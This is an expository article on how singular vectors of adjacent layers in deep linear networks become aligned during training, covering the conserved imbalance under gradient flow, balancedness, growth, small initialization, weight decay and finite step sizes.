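# Alignment of Singular Vectors Between Adjacent Layers During Training

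## Singular vectors and what it means for two layers to align

A neural network passes a vector, which is a list of numbers, through a series of layers. Most layers mainly multiply the vector by a weight matrix, whose entries are adjusted during training until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones. A weight matrix amplifies some directions in the input space a great deal and others hardly at all, and it maps the strongly amplified ones to particular directions in the output space. After training, one layer's strongest output direction is sometimes also the input direction that the next layer amplifies most. The two layers are then aligned, at least in their strongest directions. This raises the questions of how training produced the match and whether the match helps anyone understand what the network computes.

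Such a match is very unlikely to arise by chance, because two random directions in a 256-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them, ignoring its sign, averages about 0.05. Lee (2026), in *A preference for local interaction between layers emerges during training*, trained 512 small networks to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 113. With AdamW, a widely used training method, the average cosine between the strongest directions of neighboring layers rose to nearly 1. For larger networks, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports only a weak match among the top directions, which appears shortly after training begins and then fades.

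The second half of the question belongs to interpretability, which tries to work out from a network's internals how it arrives at its outputs. Single directions can be useful units for this. *Beyond Components* (2025) decomposes an attention head, a small component of a language model, into such directions and finds that different directions within one head serve distinct functions. If so, it matters which later component reads the direction that an earlier one writes. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) used only the weights of several language models to score every pairing of a component that writes with a later one that reads. The strongest scores between heads identified circuits that researchers already knew. However, a match between weights shows only that a channel exists, and real inputs may never use it.

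### The singular value decomposition

Let W be a weight matrix with m rows and n columns, so that it turns an input x with n entries into an output Wx with m entries. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes the matrix as a product of three simpler ones:

W = U Σ V^T

The columns of V are n orthonormal input directions v_1, …, v_n, meaning that each has length one and is perpendicular to the others. The columns of U are m orthonormal output directions u_1, …, u_m. The singular values σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ … ≥ 0, which can be thought of as gains, lie on the main diagonal of Σ, and all its other entries are zero.

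The formula acts on an input from right to left. First V^T measures how much of x lies along each input direction. Then Σ multiplies each amount by its gain, and U lays the results out along the output directions. An input that points exactly along v_j comes out along u_j, stretched by σ_j:

W v_j = σ_j u_j

The v_j are the right singular vectors of W, and the u_j are its left singular vectors. Among all inputs of length one, the top right singular vector v_1 produces the longest output, which points along the top left singular vector u_1. This is what it means for a layer to "read most strongly" from v_1 and "write most strongly" to u_1.

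Every matrix has an SVD, but the decomposition is not quite unique. Flipping the signs of v_j and u_j together leaves the matrix unchanged, so a cosine of −1 between two singular vectors is as good a match as +1. If σ_1 = σ_2, any two perpendicular unit vectors in the plane of v_1 and v_2 can serve as the top two right singular vectors, and the matrix has no single strongest direction. The networks in Lee's experiment start from random matrices whose nonzero singular values are all equal, so at the first step no layer has a top direction for its neighbor to match, and training has to create the strong directions as well as align them.

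### Deep linear networks and gradient flow

Practical networks apply a nonlinear function between one weight matrix and the next. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces every negative number with zero. Without these functions, what remains is a deep linear network, in which N weight matrices act one after another:

f(x) = W_N ⋯ W_2 W_1 x

A single matrix can compute anything a deep linear network can, so the reason to study such a network is how it trains. The survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025) describes several features it shares with ordinary deep networks: the error surface is not convex, the network has more parameters than it needs, and the weights evolve nonlinearly. Yet the mathematics stays tractable. Training is nonlinear because the network multiplies its weight matrices together, so how much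 a change in one matrix alters the output depends on all the others, which are changing too.

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Gradient descent repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each weight matrix, which points in the direction of steepest increase, and takes a small step the other way:

W_k ← W_k − η ∂(loss)/∂W_k

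Here η is the step size. Gradient flow is the limit in which the steps become infinitely small and the weights move along a smooth curve:

dW_k/dt = −∂(loss)/∂W_k

Exact gradient flow removes the errors that finite steps introduce, though nobody trains practical networks with it. Some relations between layers hold exactly under gradient flow but only approximately under gradient descent.

### How the overlap matrix combines two layers

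Take two adjacent layers, with layer k acting before layer k+1, and write each weight matrix as its SVD. Their product is

W_{k+1} W_k = U_{k+1} Σ_{k+1} (V_{k+1}^T U_k) Σ_k V_k^T

The bracket in the middle is the overlap matrix. Its entry in row i and column j is the cosine of the angle between the i-th direction that layer k+1 reads and the j-th direction to which layer k writes. The comparison makes sense because both sets of directions live in the same space, that of the hidden vector which leaves layer k and enters layer k+1. (Comparing the output directions of the two layers would not make sense in general, since the two outputs can even have different lengths.)

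The outermost factors, U_{k+1} and V_k^T, rotate or reflect vectors without stretching them, so the product has the same singular values as the part between them, Σ_{k+1} (V_{k+1}^T U_k) Σ_k. Each entry of that part is a singular value of the later layer times a singular value of the earlier layer, times the cosine of the angle between the corresponding right singular vector of the later layer and left singular vector of the earlier layer. If those two vectors are perpendicular, the entry is zero, however large the singular values are.

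The gains of the product of two layers depend heavily on the cosines. Suppose both layers are two-dimensional, with gains 3 and 1. If the first layer's output singular vectors match the second layer's input singular vectors in order, strong with strong and weak with weak, the overlap matrix is the identity and the product has gains 3 × 3 = 9 and 1 × 1 = 1.

Suppose the overlap is rotated by 45 degrees while each layer's gains stay the same. An input of length one along the first layer's strongest input direction leaves that layer with length 3. It then lies halfway between the second layer's strong and weak input directions, with a component of 3/√2 along each. The second layer triples the strong component and leaves the weak one unchanged, so the output has length √45, or about 6.71. The product's top gain is slightly higher, at 6.95, and is reached by an input tilted about 15 degrees from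 the first layer's strongest input direction. The product's other gain is 1.29. The product's strongest input direction is therefore no longer a singular vector of the first layer, nor is its strongest output direction a singular vector of the second.

At 90 degrees, the first layer's strong output direction lines up with the second layer's weak input direction, and its weak output direction lines up with the strong input direction. Both routes have gain 3, so the product amplifies all directions equally. For a rotation by an angle θ, the two gains of the product differ by 8 |cos θ| and always multiply to 9. Rotation therefore changes how the amplification is divided between the two gains, and the division is most uneven when the layers align in order, strong with strong and weak with weak.

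### Three strengths of the claim

Authors use "alignment" for claims of different strength, and a result about one of them need not carry over to another.

The weakest claim is that |v_{k+1}^T u_k| equals or approaches 1, where u_k is the top left singular vector of layer k and v_{k+1} is the top right singular vector of layer k+1. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, proved that it approaches 1 for single-output linear networks trained to classify linearly separable data into two classes, under conditions on the loss and the initial weights. They also proved that each weight matrix, divided by its norm, approaches the rank-one matrix u_k v_k^T, so the other singular values become negligible relative to the largest. This is not guaranteed in other networks. If a layer has singular values 3, 2.9 and 2.8, perfect alignment of the top vectors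 leaves most of what the layer does undescribed.

A stronger claim is that all the singular vectors match in order of their gains. Wendin and Altafini define an aligned network as one where V_{k+1}^T U_k = I for every adjacent pair of layers, where I is the identity matrix. Since the signs of singular vectors are arbitrary, diagonal entries of −1 also count as matches. Layer alignment, without further qualification, means this in-order match. The two layers can have different gains, so a layer with gains 3 and 1 can feed a layer with gains 5 and 2 in perfect alignment. Balancedness, which gradient flow preserves, is stricter because it also requires equal gains.

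Radhakrishnan, Nichani and colleagues (2020), in *On Alignment in Deep Linear Neural Networks*, do not require singular vectors to match in order. They use an "unsorted, signed" SVD, in which the diagonal entries of Σ may be in any order and may be negative. They call a network aligned if its layers have such decompositions with U_k = V_{k+1} for every pair of adjacent layers. When the gains within each layer are all different and nonzero, alignment means the overlap matrix has a single +1 or −1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. This definition is looser than matching in order, but it still covers every direction, unlike a definition that matches only the top vectors.

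The last two definitions give opposite results for the 90-degree example. Its overlap matrix swaps the two directions, so the pair is aligned under Radhakrishnan and colleagues' definition but as misaligned as possible under the definition that matches strong directions with strong ones. If a third layer is added with the same gains and another swap, the two routes have gains 3 × 1 × 3 = 9 and 1 × 3 × 1 = 3. Each direction still has exactly one match in the next layer, which is enough for the algebra. But the strong directions no longer reinforce each other from layer to layer, and a measure that compares only the top vectors would be zero.

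All three definitions describe a network at one moment. Radhakrishnan and colleagues started a small linear network with its layers aligned and trained it on random inputs and targets, but the layers did not stay aligned.

### How an aligned network collapses to one SVD

In a network of N layers, an overlap matrix sits between every two neighboring gain matrices. If all the overlap matrices equal the identity, they drop out of the product:

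W_N ⋯ W_1 = U_N (Σ_N ⋯ Σ_1) V_1^T

The right-hand side is an SVD. Its input directions are those of the first layer, its output directions are those of the last, and each gain is the product of the layers' corresponding gains. When layers are unaligned, the SVD of their product can't be read from their individual SVDs in this way, as the 15-degree tilt in the two-layer example showed. When alignment involves reordering and sign changes, the formula still holds for the unsorted, signed decompositions.

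The network then splits into separate chains, or modes. An input along the j-th right singular vector of the first layer leaves along its j-th left singular vector, which is also the j-th right singular vector of the second layer, and so on to the output. Depth amplifies differences between modes. If ten layers each have gains of 3 and 1 and are aligned in order, the overall gains are 59,049 and 1. If the singular vectors also stay fixed during training, only the gains are left to learn, so the matrix problem reduces to a set of scalar problems.

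Alignment nevertheless depends on how the layers are factored, and the function that the network computes does not determine it. The pair with the 45-degree overlap has a product with gains 6.95 and 1.29. A different pair of layers, aligned in order and each with gains of about 2.64 and 1.14, can compute exactly the same product with smaller weights. The squared weights of the original pair add up to 20, and those of the aligned pair to about 16.5. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved that, for any fixed product of two layers, an aligned pair with equal gains attains the smallest possible sum of squared weights. Similarly, Ji and Telgarsky note that the networks in their theorem do not, in the limit, "waste norm" on components that disappear when the layers are multiplied together.

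The first half of the opening question therefore has a precise meaning, at least for linear networks. Many sets of weights give the same outputs, and training that ends in alignment has reached a special one among them. Since an aligned network and an unaligned one can have the same final outputs, explaining the alignment requires looking at how the weights change during training.

### Reading and writing in a transformer

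Most current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer's blocks as reading from and writing to a residual stream, rather than simply feeding one another in sequence. The stream is a running vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), and every block adds its output to it. An attention block contains several heads, each with four matrices. W_Q and W_K read the stream to form queries and keys, whose dot products determine how much each token draws on the others. W_V reads the content that the head moves between tokens, and W_O writes the result back to the stream. The other kind of block, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each token separately. Its input matrix reads from the stream, a nonlinear function acts on each resulting number, and its output matrix writes back.

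Which matrices count as adjacent is therefore less obvious than in a linear network. Inside a head, no nonlinear function is applied to the vectors between W_V and W_O, so the product of these matrices is much like that of two linear layers. Between blocks, the natural comparison pairs a matrix that writes to the stream with one that reads from it. Elhage and colleagues call the product of two such matrices "virtual weights". The two blocks may be many layers apart, because what a block writes stays in the stream until a later block removes it.

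## The quantity gradient flow conserves between adjacent layers

Training changes every weight matrix in a deep linear network. Under gradient flow, however, one combination of each adjacent pair of matrices stays exactly constant throughout training. This is the imbalance:

D_k = W_{k+1}^T W_{k+1} − W_k W_k^T

The eigenvectors of W_k W_k^T, the directions this matrix stretches without turning, are the left singular vectors of layer k, and its eigenvalues are that layer's squared gains. The eigenvectors of W_{k+1}^T W_{k+1} are the right singular vectors of layer k+1, and its eigenvalues are that layer's squared gains. The imbalance therefore compares the later layer's input directions and gains with the earlier layer's output directions and gains.

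### Deriving the conservation law

Let W = W_N ⋯ W_1 be the product of all the layers, and let G be the gradient of the loss L with respect to W, as if W were a single matrix. The loss depends on the layers only through W, so the chain rule gives

∂L/∂W_k = (W_N ⋯ W_{k+1})^T G (W_{k−1} ⋯ W_1)^T

where an empty product counts as the identity. In the same formula for layer k+1, the left bracket lacks W_{k+1} and the right bracket gains W_k. Multiplying that formula by W_{k+1}^T from the left supplies the missing factor. Multiplying the formula for layer k by W_k^T from the right does the same on the other side. Both results equal (W_N ⋯ W_{k+1})^T G (W_k ⋯ W_1)^T, so

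W_{k+1}^T ∂L/∂W_{k+1} = (∂L/∂W_k) W_k^T

Under gradient flow each weight matrix moves at a velocity equal to minus its gradient, which turns the identity into a statement about motion:

W_{k+1}^T (dW_{k+1}/dt) = (dW_k/dt) W_k^T

We now add the transpose of each side to that side. By the product rule, the left side becomes the rate of change of W_{k+1}^T W_{k+1}, and the right side becomes the rate of change of W_k W_k^T. The two rates are equal, so dD_k/dt = 0.

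The data and the loss enter only through G, which appears identically on both sides, so the law holds for any data set and any differentiable loss on the network's outputs. The law reflects a symmetry of the loss. For any invertible matrix P, replacing W_k with P W_k and W_{k+1} with W_{k+1} P^{-1} leaves the product, and therefore the loss, unchanged. A gradient has no component along directions in which the loss is constant, and applying this to P close to the identity gives the equation that relates the two gradients.

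Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018), in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks*, derived the law for fully linear networks. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, showed that it holds for any two consecutive layers with no nonlinear function between them. For a single training example, let u be the vector that enters layer k, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector that leaves layer k+1. Then ∂L/∂W_k = W_{k+1}^T g u^T and ∂L/∂W_{k+1} = g u^T W_k^T, so both sides of the identity equal W_{k+1}^T g u^T W_k^T. The rest of the network can be nonlinear because it affects only u and g.

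Because D_k is symmetric, a hidden layer of width d has up to d(d+1)/2 separate conserved numbers, by Wendin and Altafini's count. A layer of width 256 has up to 32,896.

### What zero imbalance forces

Suppose D_k = 0. Substituting the SVDs of the two layers gives

V_{k+1} Σ_{k+1}^T Σ_{k+1} V_{k+1}^T = U_k Σ_k Σ_k^T U_k^T

Each side is an eigenvalue decomposition of the same symmetric matrix, so the eigenvalues match and the two layers have the same gains. An eigenvalue that occurs once has a single eigenvector, up to sign, so the corresponding singular vectors match too. Balancedness thus implies layer alignment, in order of gain. If every pair of adjacent layers is balanced, all N layers share the same nonzero gains, and each gain of the product is the N-th power of a shared gain. For example, in a balanced three-layer network whose product has gains 27 and 8, every layer has gains 3 and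 2.

A network that starts balanced stays balanced under gradient flow, so its layers are aligned throughout training. Their singular vectors may rotate as the network learns, but the left singular vectors of one layer rotate together with the right singular vectors of the next. Radhakrishnan and colleagues say training preserves alignment only if the singular vectors at the hidden layers also stay fixed. A balanced network can violate this condition while its layers remain aligned.

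When two singular values are equal, zero imbalance makes adjacent layers share the plane spanned by the two corresponding singular vectors, but not necessarily the individual vectors within it. If every layer starts as the identity matrix, for example, the network is exactly balanced, but all its singular values are equal, so no direction is strongest. Once training separates the singular values, balance forces the corresponding singular vectors of adjacent layers to match.

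Zero gains behave like any other repeated gain. Layer k+1 maps to zero exactly the directions orthogonal to all of layer k's outputs, but the axes within that space are arbitrary. When the layers have different widths, their nonzero gains still match, and the larger matrix has extra zero gains. Balance therefore means that no layer can have a higher rank (number of nonzero gains) than the narrowest one. Ji and Telgarsky point out that in a network with a single output, exact balance means every layer has rank one.

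Layers that are aligned but not balanced stay aligned during training if D_k is a multiple of the identity, because its two terms then always have the same eigenvectors in the same order. Otherwise, they can easily lose their alignment. For the earlier pair with gains 3 and 1 feeding gains 5 and 2, D_k has eigenvalues 25 − 9 = 16 and 4 − 1 = 3 along the two shared directions. Training does not change D_k, so these directions stay fixed. If training turns one layer's singular vectors away from them, the other layer's singular vectors generally cannot turn to match, and the alignment breaks.

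### The weaker law for norms

The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace of W W^T, like that of W^T W, is the sum of the squares of all the weights in W, known as its squared Frobenius norm and written ‖W‖². Taking the trace of the conservation law therefore gives

‖W_{k+1}‖² − ‖W_k‖² = constant

The difference in squared norms is one number per pair of layers and carries no information about directions. The earlier two-dimensional layers, with gains 3 and 1 and a 45-degree rotation between them, each have a squared norm of 10, so the difference is zero. But in the coordinates of the first layer's output directions, the imbalance has rows (−4, 4) and (4, 4). Gradient flow conserves this imbalance, so it will never balance the pair.

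The norm law also holds in ReLU networks, where Du and colleagues tested it using ordinary gradient descent with a small step size. They trained a three-layer network with 1,000 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and 10 outputs, and drew all the initial weights from the same distribution. The layers' expected initial squared norms were 10, 1 and 0.1 because the matrices had different numbers of entries. After 10,000 steps, the squared norms were 55.50, 45.65 and 45.46. The difference between the first two layers had changed only from about 9 to 9.85, while their ratio had dropped from about 10 to 1.2.

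### Two weights and one product

The smallest possible example has one weight per layer and a product w_2 w_1 that training must bring to some target. The imbalance is now the number D = w_2² − w_1². Together with the product p it determines both weights up to sign, by a formula that Min, Tarmoun and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks*, use as a warm-up:

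w_1² = (−D + √(D² + 4p²)) / 2 and w_2² = (D + √(D² + 4p²)) / 2

If gradient flow starts from w_1 = 0.1 and w_2 = 0.5 and brings the product to 2, the imbalance stays at 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24, which gives final values of w_1 ≈ 1.37 and w_2 ≈ 1.46. The table compares this start with one ten times smaller and a very lopsided one.

| Start (w_1, w_2) | Imbalance | End (w_1, w_2) | Ratio w_2/w_1, start to end |
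|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.5 | 0.24 | 1.37, 1.46 | 5 to 1.06 |
| 0.01, 0.05 | 0.0024 | 1.4138, 1.4146 | 5 to 1.0006 |
| 0.1, 3 | 8.99 | 0.65, 3.07 | 30 to 4.7 |

The imbalance does not shrink in the first two rows, but the weights grow so much larger than it that they end up nearly equal. In the last row, the larger weight was already big enough to reach the target with little growth, and the two weights remain far apart.

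### Random initialization is not balanced

Gradient flow preserves any imbalance exactly, whether or not it is zero. *Learning deep linear neural networks* (2019) illustrates this with a small simulation of a two-layer autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. W_2 converged to the transpose of W_1 when the initial weights were balanced, but not when they were unbalanced. Under gradient flow, unbalanced weights cannot converge to W_2 = W_1^T, because the imbalance would then be zero.

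The practical effect of this conservation depends on how large the imbalance is when training begins. Common initialization schemes draw each weight independently, with mean zero and a variance on the order of 1/d for a layer of width d. For two square layers whose entries are Gaussian with variance exactly 1/d, the expected squared Frobenius norm is 2d + 1 for W_k W_k^T and 2d + 2 for the imbalance. Both terms in the imbalance have the identity matrix as their mean, so subtracting them cancels the means, but the variances of their random fluctuations add. At a width of 256, both norms are about 22.7, so the imbalance is about as large as the matrices being subtracted.

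The layers' norms do not reveal this. At the same width, each layer has a squared norm of about 256, and the two squared norms typically differ by only about 2. Du and colleagues are right that the usual schemes start with small differences in norm, but that concerns only the trace of the imbalance. The rest of the matrix reflects the unrelated directions of the two layers' singular vectors.

Min and colleagues analyze a two-layer linear network with a wide hidden layer. With 20 inputs, 5 outputs and at least 25 hidden units, a random initialization almost surely gives the imbalance 20 negative eigenvalues and 5 positive ones (in the sign convention used here). The negative ones come from the 20-dimensional space the first layer writes to, and the positive ones from the 5-dimensional space the second layer reads from. These two spaces are almost perpendicular when the hidden layer is very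 wide, but a balanced network of this shape would need them to coincide, with at most 5 dimensions each. Widening the hidden layer doesn't remove the imbalance. Min and colleagues prove that if the weights have variance 1/h, where h is the hidden width, a measure of the imbalance built from two of its eigenvalues exceeds 1 with high probability once h is large enough.

The conservation law alone does not predict alignment in ordinary training. Gradient flow keeps the difference between W_{k+1}^T W_{k+1} and W_k W_k^T constant, but at a standard random initialization this difference is large enough to leave the singular vectors of the two layers unrelated. Any alignment that develops from there needs another cause, such as growth of the weights. Finite step sizes, weight decay and optimizers such as Adam can also change this difference.

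### Why theorists assume balance

One reason is that balance makes the equations close. In a two-layer network under gradient flow, the product W = W_2 W_1 changes at the rate

dW/dt = −W_2 W_2^T G − G W_1^T W_1

Using this equation requires knowing each layer separately, because many pairs of layers have the same product. If the imbalance is zero, W_2 W_2^T is the matrix square root of W W^T, and W_1^T W_1 is the square root of W^T W, so the right-hand side depends on W alone. Arora, Cohen and Hazan assumed a balanced start to derive such an equation for any depth. Under that equation, the layered network trains like a single matrix whose updates favor directions in which it already has large gains.

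Balance also helps prove that training succeeds. Arora, Golowich and colleagues (2018), in *A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, call a network δ-balanced if every imbalance has a Frobenius norm of at most δ. For the squared loss on suitably normalized data, they proved that gradient descent with a small enough step size converges to the lowest possible loss at a geometric rate. Their theorem requires approximate balance, wide enough hidden layers, and an initial loss below that of any rank-deficient solution. They also constructed cases in which training fails without approximate balance. They could not fully analyze the usual initialization, with independent Gaussian weights in each layer, and left it as an open problem.

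Near-zero initialization is the usual justification for assuming zero imbalance. Multiplying all the weights by 0.01 multiplies the imbalance by 0.0001, and under gradient flow the imbalance stays that small while the weights grow. Treating a small imbalance as zero is a controlled approximation. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (2020) proves that if the imbalances are at most ε in a suitable norm, there is an exactly balanced network whose l-th layer is within (l − 1)√ε of the original l-th layer.

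A network with weights close to zero trains slowly, though, and if all the weights are exactly zero, a network with two or more layers has zero gradient and never trains. In one regression experiment by Arora, Cohen and Hazan, a four-layer linear network with near-zero weights made visible progress only after about 65,000 steps, and an eight-layer one still seemed stuck after 100,000. Both made progress immediately when the layers started at or near the identity, which is also a balanced start.

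Imbalance between layers can speed up training. With two scalar weights and a squared loss, the loss shrinks at a relative rate of 2(w_1² + w_2²), which equals 2√(D² + 4p²), so a larger imbalance means faster learning at the same product. The lopsided start in the table has an initial rate of about 18, compared with 0.52 for the first row, and most of that gap comes from the imbalance. Min and colleagues saw the same effect in a network with 500 hidden units. They compared several starts that computed the same function but divided it differently between the layers, and the balanced start was the slowest with a fixed small step size.

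## How layers that start unaligned become aligned

A randomly initialized network starts with a large imbalance between adjacent layers, and gradient flow preserves it. The layers can still align in two ways. The weights can grow until the imbalance is negligible by comparison, or the imbalance can change because of something gradient flow leaves out, such as weight decay or finite step size.

### Growth without limit

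The theorem of Ji and Telgarsky is the clearest case of alignment through growth. It applies to a deep linear network with one output that sorts inputs into two classes, labeled +1 and −1. The theorem assumes that a flat boundary through the origin separates the classes perfectly. It also assumes that the loss on each example is a smooth, strictly decreasing function of z, the label times the output. This function must approach zero as z goes to infinity and grow without bound as z goes to minus infinity. The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−z)), meets these conditions, but the squared error does not.

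At the initial weights, the loss must have a nonzero gradient and be no higher than the loss of a network that always outputs zero. Setting the first layer to zero meets both conditions, provided the product of the other layers is not zero. Without these conditions, training can fail. For example, suppose two scalar weights start at opposite values but should have a positive product. Under the exponential loss, they stay opposite and shrink toward zero.

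Under these assumptions gradient flow drives the loss to zero. Since the loss reaches zero only when the outputs are infinite, at least one layer must grow without bound, and the conserved differences in squared norm then force every layer to grow. Alignment follows from a bound that holds throughout training:

⟨v_{k+1}, u_k⟩² ≥ 1 − (C + ‖W_{k+1}(0)‖₂² + ‖W_k(0)‖₂²) / ‖W_{k+1}‖₂²

Here ‖W‖₂ is the largest singular value of W. The constant C is the largest squared Frobenius norm of any layer, minus that of the last layer, plus the sum of ‖D_k(0)‖₂ over all adjacent pairs of layers. C depends only on the initial weights, so the numerator stays fixed while the denominator grows.

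The proof uses only the conservation law and the single output. With one output, the last layer is a single row with only one nonzero gain. From each layer to the one before it, the norm law fixes how the total squared gain changes, and the imbalance limits how far the top squared gain can drop. So in every layer, the squared gains other than the top one add up to at most C, however large the layer becomes. Each layer, divided by its norm, therefore approaches rank one.

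When the input to layer k+1 is u_k, the strongest output direction of layer k, the conservation law implies that the squared length of the output is at least ‖W_k‖₂² − ‖W_k(0)‖₂². The law also gives ‖W_k‖₂² ≥ ‖W_{k+1}‖₂² − ‖W_{k+1}(0)‖₂². Layer k+1 therefore amplifies u_k almost as much as it amplifies any vector. But it has only one strong input direction, v_{k+1}, and its other directions contribute at most C, so the squared length is at most ⟨v_{k+1}, u_k⟩² ‖W_{k+1}‖₂² + C. Combining the three inequalities gives the bound.

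If the numerator in the bound is 2, the squared cosine is at least 1 − 2/25 = 0.92 when the later layer's top gain reaches 5, and at least 0.995 when it reaches 20. Reaching gains of this size can require training far past the point where it would normally stop. Three aligned layers with top gains of 5 have a product with a gain of about 125. If the inputs have length at most one and the best boundary leaves a margin of 0.1, the exponential loss on the hardest examples is then about e^(−12.5), or 0.000004. With gains of 20 it is about e^(−800), which is too small to represent in double precision. The bound guarantees only a minimum level of alignment, so the layers may align much earlier.

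For the exponential and logistic losses, Ji and Telgarsky also found the direction that the first layer aligns with. The maximum-margin direction is the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary whose nearest examples, called support vectors, are as far away as possible. If the support vectors span the input space, then for almost all data sets the first layer's top right singular vector converges to this direction, up to sign. The product of all the layers also converges to it, so the deep network learns the boundary that a support vector machine would choose. The first layer aligns with this direction because the part of W_1 perpendicular to it stops growing once it makes up more than a small fraction of the layer, while W_1 as a whole keeps growing.

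The theorem gives no rate of alignment. Its bound depends on the size of the weights, not on time, and the proof that the weights grow shows only that they spend a finite time in any bounded region. The constant that limits this time comes from an argument by contradiction, which does not give its value. The theorem covers only linear networks, though Ji and Telgarsky saw a weaker tendency toward rank one in the fully connected layers of AlexNet, an image classifier.

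### Small initial weights

The numerator of the bound scales with the square of the initial weights. Making those weights ten times smaller reduces it from 2 to 0.02, and a top gain of 1 then guarantees a squared cosine of at least 0.98. If the weights start small enough, the layers can closely align without the weights growing without limit, so this also works for the squared error, where the weights stop at a finite size.

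The bound does not show when alignment happens relative to learning. In *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) showed that alignment can come first, while the loss has barely changed, an effect they call "silent alignment". Their simplest case is a two-layer linear network with one output, w_2^T W_1 x, trained with squared error. The target is s β^T x, where β is a unit vector and s is the signal strength. The data are whitened, so the inputs vary equally in all directions.

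While the weights are tiny, so are the outputs, and the error is practically the whole target. Let b = W_1 β be the first layer's output for the input β. Ignoring higher-order terms, gradient flow gives

dw_2/dt = s b and db/dt = s w_2

The sum w_2 + b grows like e^(st) and the difference w_2 − b shrinks like e^(−st), so w_2 and b, which start out unrelated, soon become nearly equal. The second layer responds only to the component of its input along w_2, and the rest of W_1 does not change in this phase, so the first layer's top left singular vector turns toward b and hence toward w_2. The imbalance stays constant throughout because it depends on products of the sum and the difference, in which the exponential factors cancel.

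A worked case shows how early this happens. Let s = 1, let the hidden layer be as wide as the input, with both very wide, and let w_2 and b start with length 0.01. A standard result on random matrices then gives the cosine between the two layers' top singular vectors:

| Time | Cosine between top singular vectors | Share of the target learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.04% |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.3% |
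| 3 | above 0.9999 | 2% |
| 5 | above 0.9999 | about half |

An initial scale ten times smaller would leave the early cosines unchanged but delay learning by about 2.3 time units. In general, Atanasov and colleagues find that alignment takes time of order 1/s whatever the initial scale ε, while the loss starts to fall at a time of order (1/s) log(s/ε²).

Their experiments measured how well the network's tangent kernel aligned with the target, not how well adjacent layers matched. The tangent kernel describes how much a small training step on one input changes the output for another. In a two-layer ReLU network trained on 1,000 whitened images of handwritten zeros and ones, the kernel aligned at about time 50, and the loss began to change at about time 300. In their theory, a small initial imbalance keeps every layer close to rank one and matched to the next.

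If the data are not whitened, the first layer initially turns toward Σβ, where Σ is the correlation matrix of the inputs, and has to rotate to β while the loss is falling. This disrupts the silent alignment of the kernel. But the rotation is on the input side of the first layer, and the layer's output side stays matched to the second layer because the imbalance is small.

Depth also weakens the separation in time between alignment and the drop in loss. With L ≥ 3 layers, each layer's gradient contains a product of at least two small matrices, so early growth is slower than exponential. The time to align and the time to halve the loss both scale as ε^(−(L−2)), so smaller initial weights no longer increase the ratio between them. In simulations of three-layer linear networks with 30 inputs and 50 hidden units, the first layer still turned toward the target before the loss halved.

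### Weight decay and minimum norm

Growth leaves the imbalance in place and makes it relatively small. Weight decay removes it. Let G_k be the gradient of the unpenalized loss with respect to W_k, and add the penalty (λ/2) Σ_k ‖W_k‖² to the loss. Gradient flow becomes

dW_k/dt = −G_k − λ W_k

The two terms of the imbalance now change at the rates

d(W_{k+1}^T W_{k+1})/dt = −(W_{k+1}^T G_{k+1} + G_{k+1}^T W_{k+1}) − 2λ W_{k+1}^T W_{k+1}

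d(W_k W_k^T)/dt = −(G_k W_k^T + W_k G_k^T) − 2λ W_k W_k^T

The brackets are equal, by the identity W_{k+1}^T G_{k+1} = G_k W_k^T from which the conservation law follows. Subtracting leaves dD_k/dt = −2λ D_k, so

D_k(t) = e^(−2λt) D_k(0)

Every entry of the imbalance decays at the same rate, regardless of the data and the loss. One gradient descent step of size η covers a time η, so the imbalance halves about every ln 2 / (2ηλ) steps. That is roughly 6,900 steps with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, and about 35,000 with η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01.

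A vanishing imbalance aligns the layers only in directions where the weights stay nonzero. If the gradient of the loss were zero, weight decay would shrink all the layers' weights in proportion without improving their alignment. Suppose two scalar weights should have the product s, with half the squared error as the loss. If s is larger than the weight decay coefficient λ, the best nonzero solution has equal weights and a product of s − λ. If s is smaller than λ, both weights go to zero. Weight decay therefore aligns the directions that the task supports strongly enough and eliminates the others.

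The same preference shows up in the total size of the weights. For a given product P, two aligned layers with equal gains have the smallest total squared weights, a result that Radhakrishnan and colleagues derive from the bound

‖W_1‖² + ‖W_2‖² ≥ 2 Σ_i σ_i(P)

The proof uses a standard matrix inequality: twice the i-th singular value of W_2 W_1 is at most the i-th singular value of W_2^T W_2 + W_1 W_1^T. Summing the right side over i gives the trace of that matrix, which is the sum of the squared weights. Equality holds when the product P = W_2 W_1 = U Σ V^T is split so that each layer gets the square roots of the singular values, with W_1 = Q Σ^(1/2) V^T and W_2 = U Σ^(1/2) Q^T for any orthogonal matrix Q.

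For two layers, the minimum penalty is therefore λ times the sum of the product's gains, which is why the penalty subtracts λ from the target in the scalar example. Minimum norm requires the layers to align along the same hidden directions, but it doesn't determine which directions those are, because Q can be chosen freely.

Without weight decay, the minimum-norm argument is weaker. Radhakrishnan and colleagues cite a result that stochastic gradient descent from near-zero weights ends close to the minimum-norm solution in overparameterized models, so they expect nearly aligned layers. The small starting scale is essential because a minimum-norm pair of layers has zero imbalance, which gradient flow cannot reach from an unbalanced start.

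### Finite steps and gradient noise

Gradient descent with a finite step also breaks the conservation law, but only at second order. After one step W_k becomes W_k − ηG_k, and expanding the new imbalance gives

D_k(new) = D_k + η² (G_{k+1}^T G_{k+1} − G_k G_k^T)

The terms proportional to η cancel by the same identity as before. What remains can in principle accumulate over many steps.

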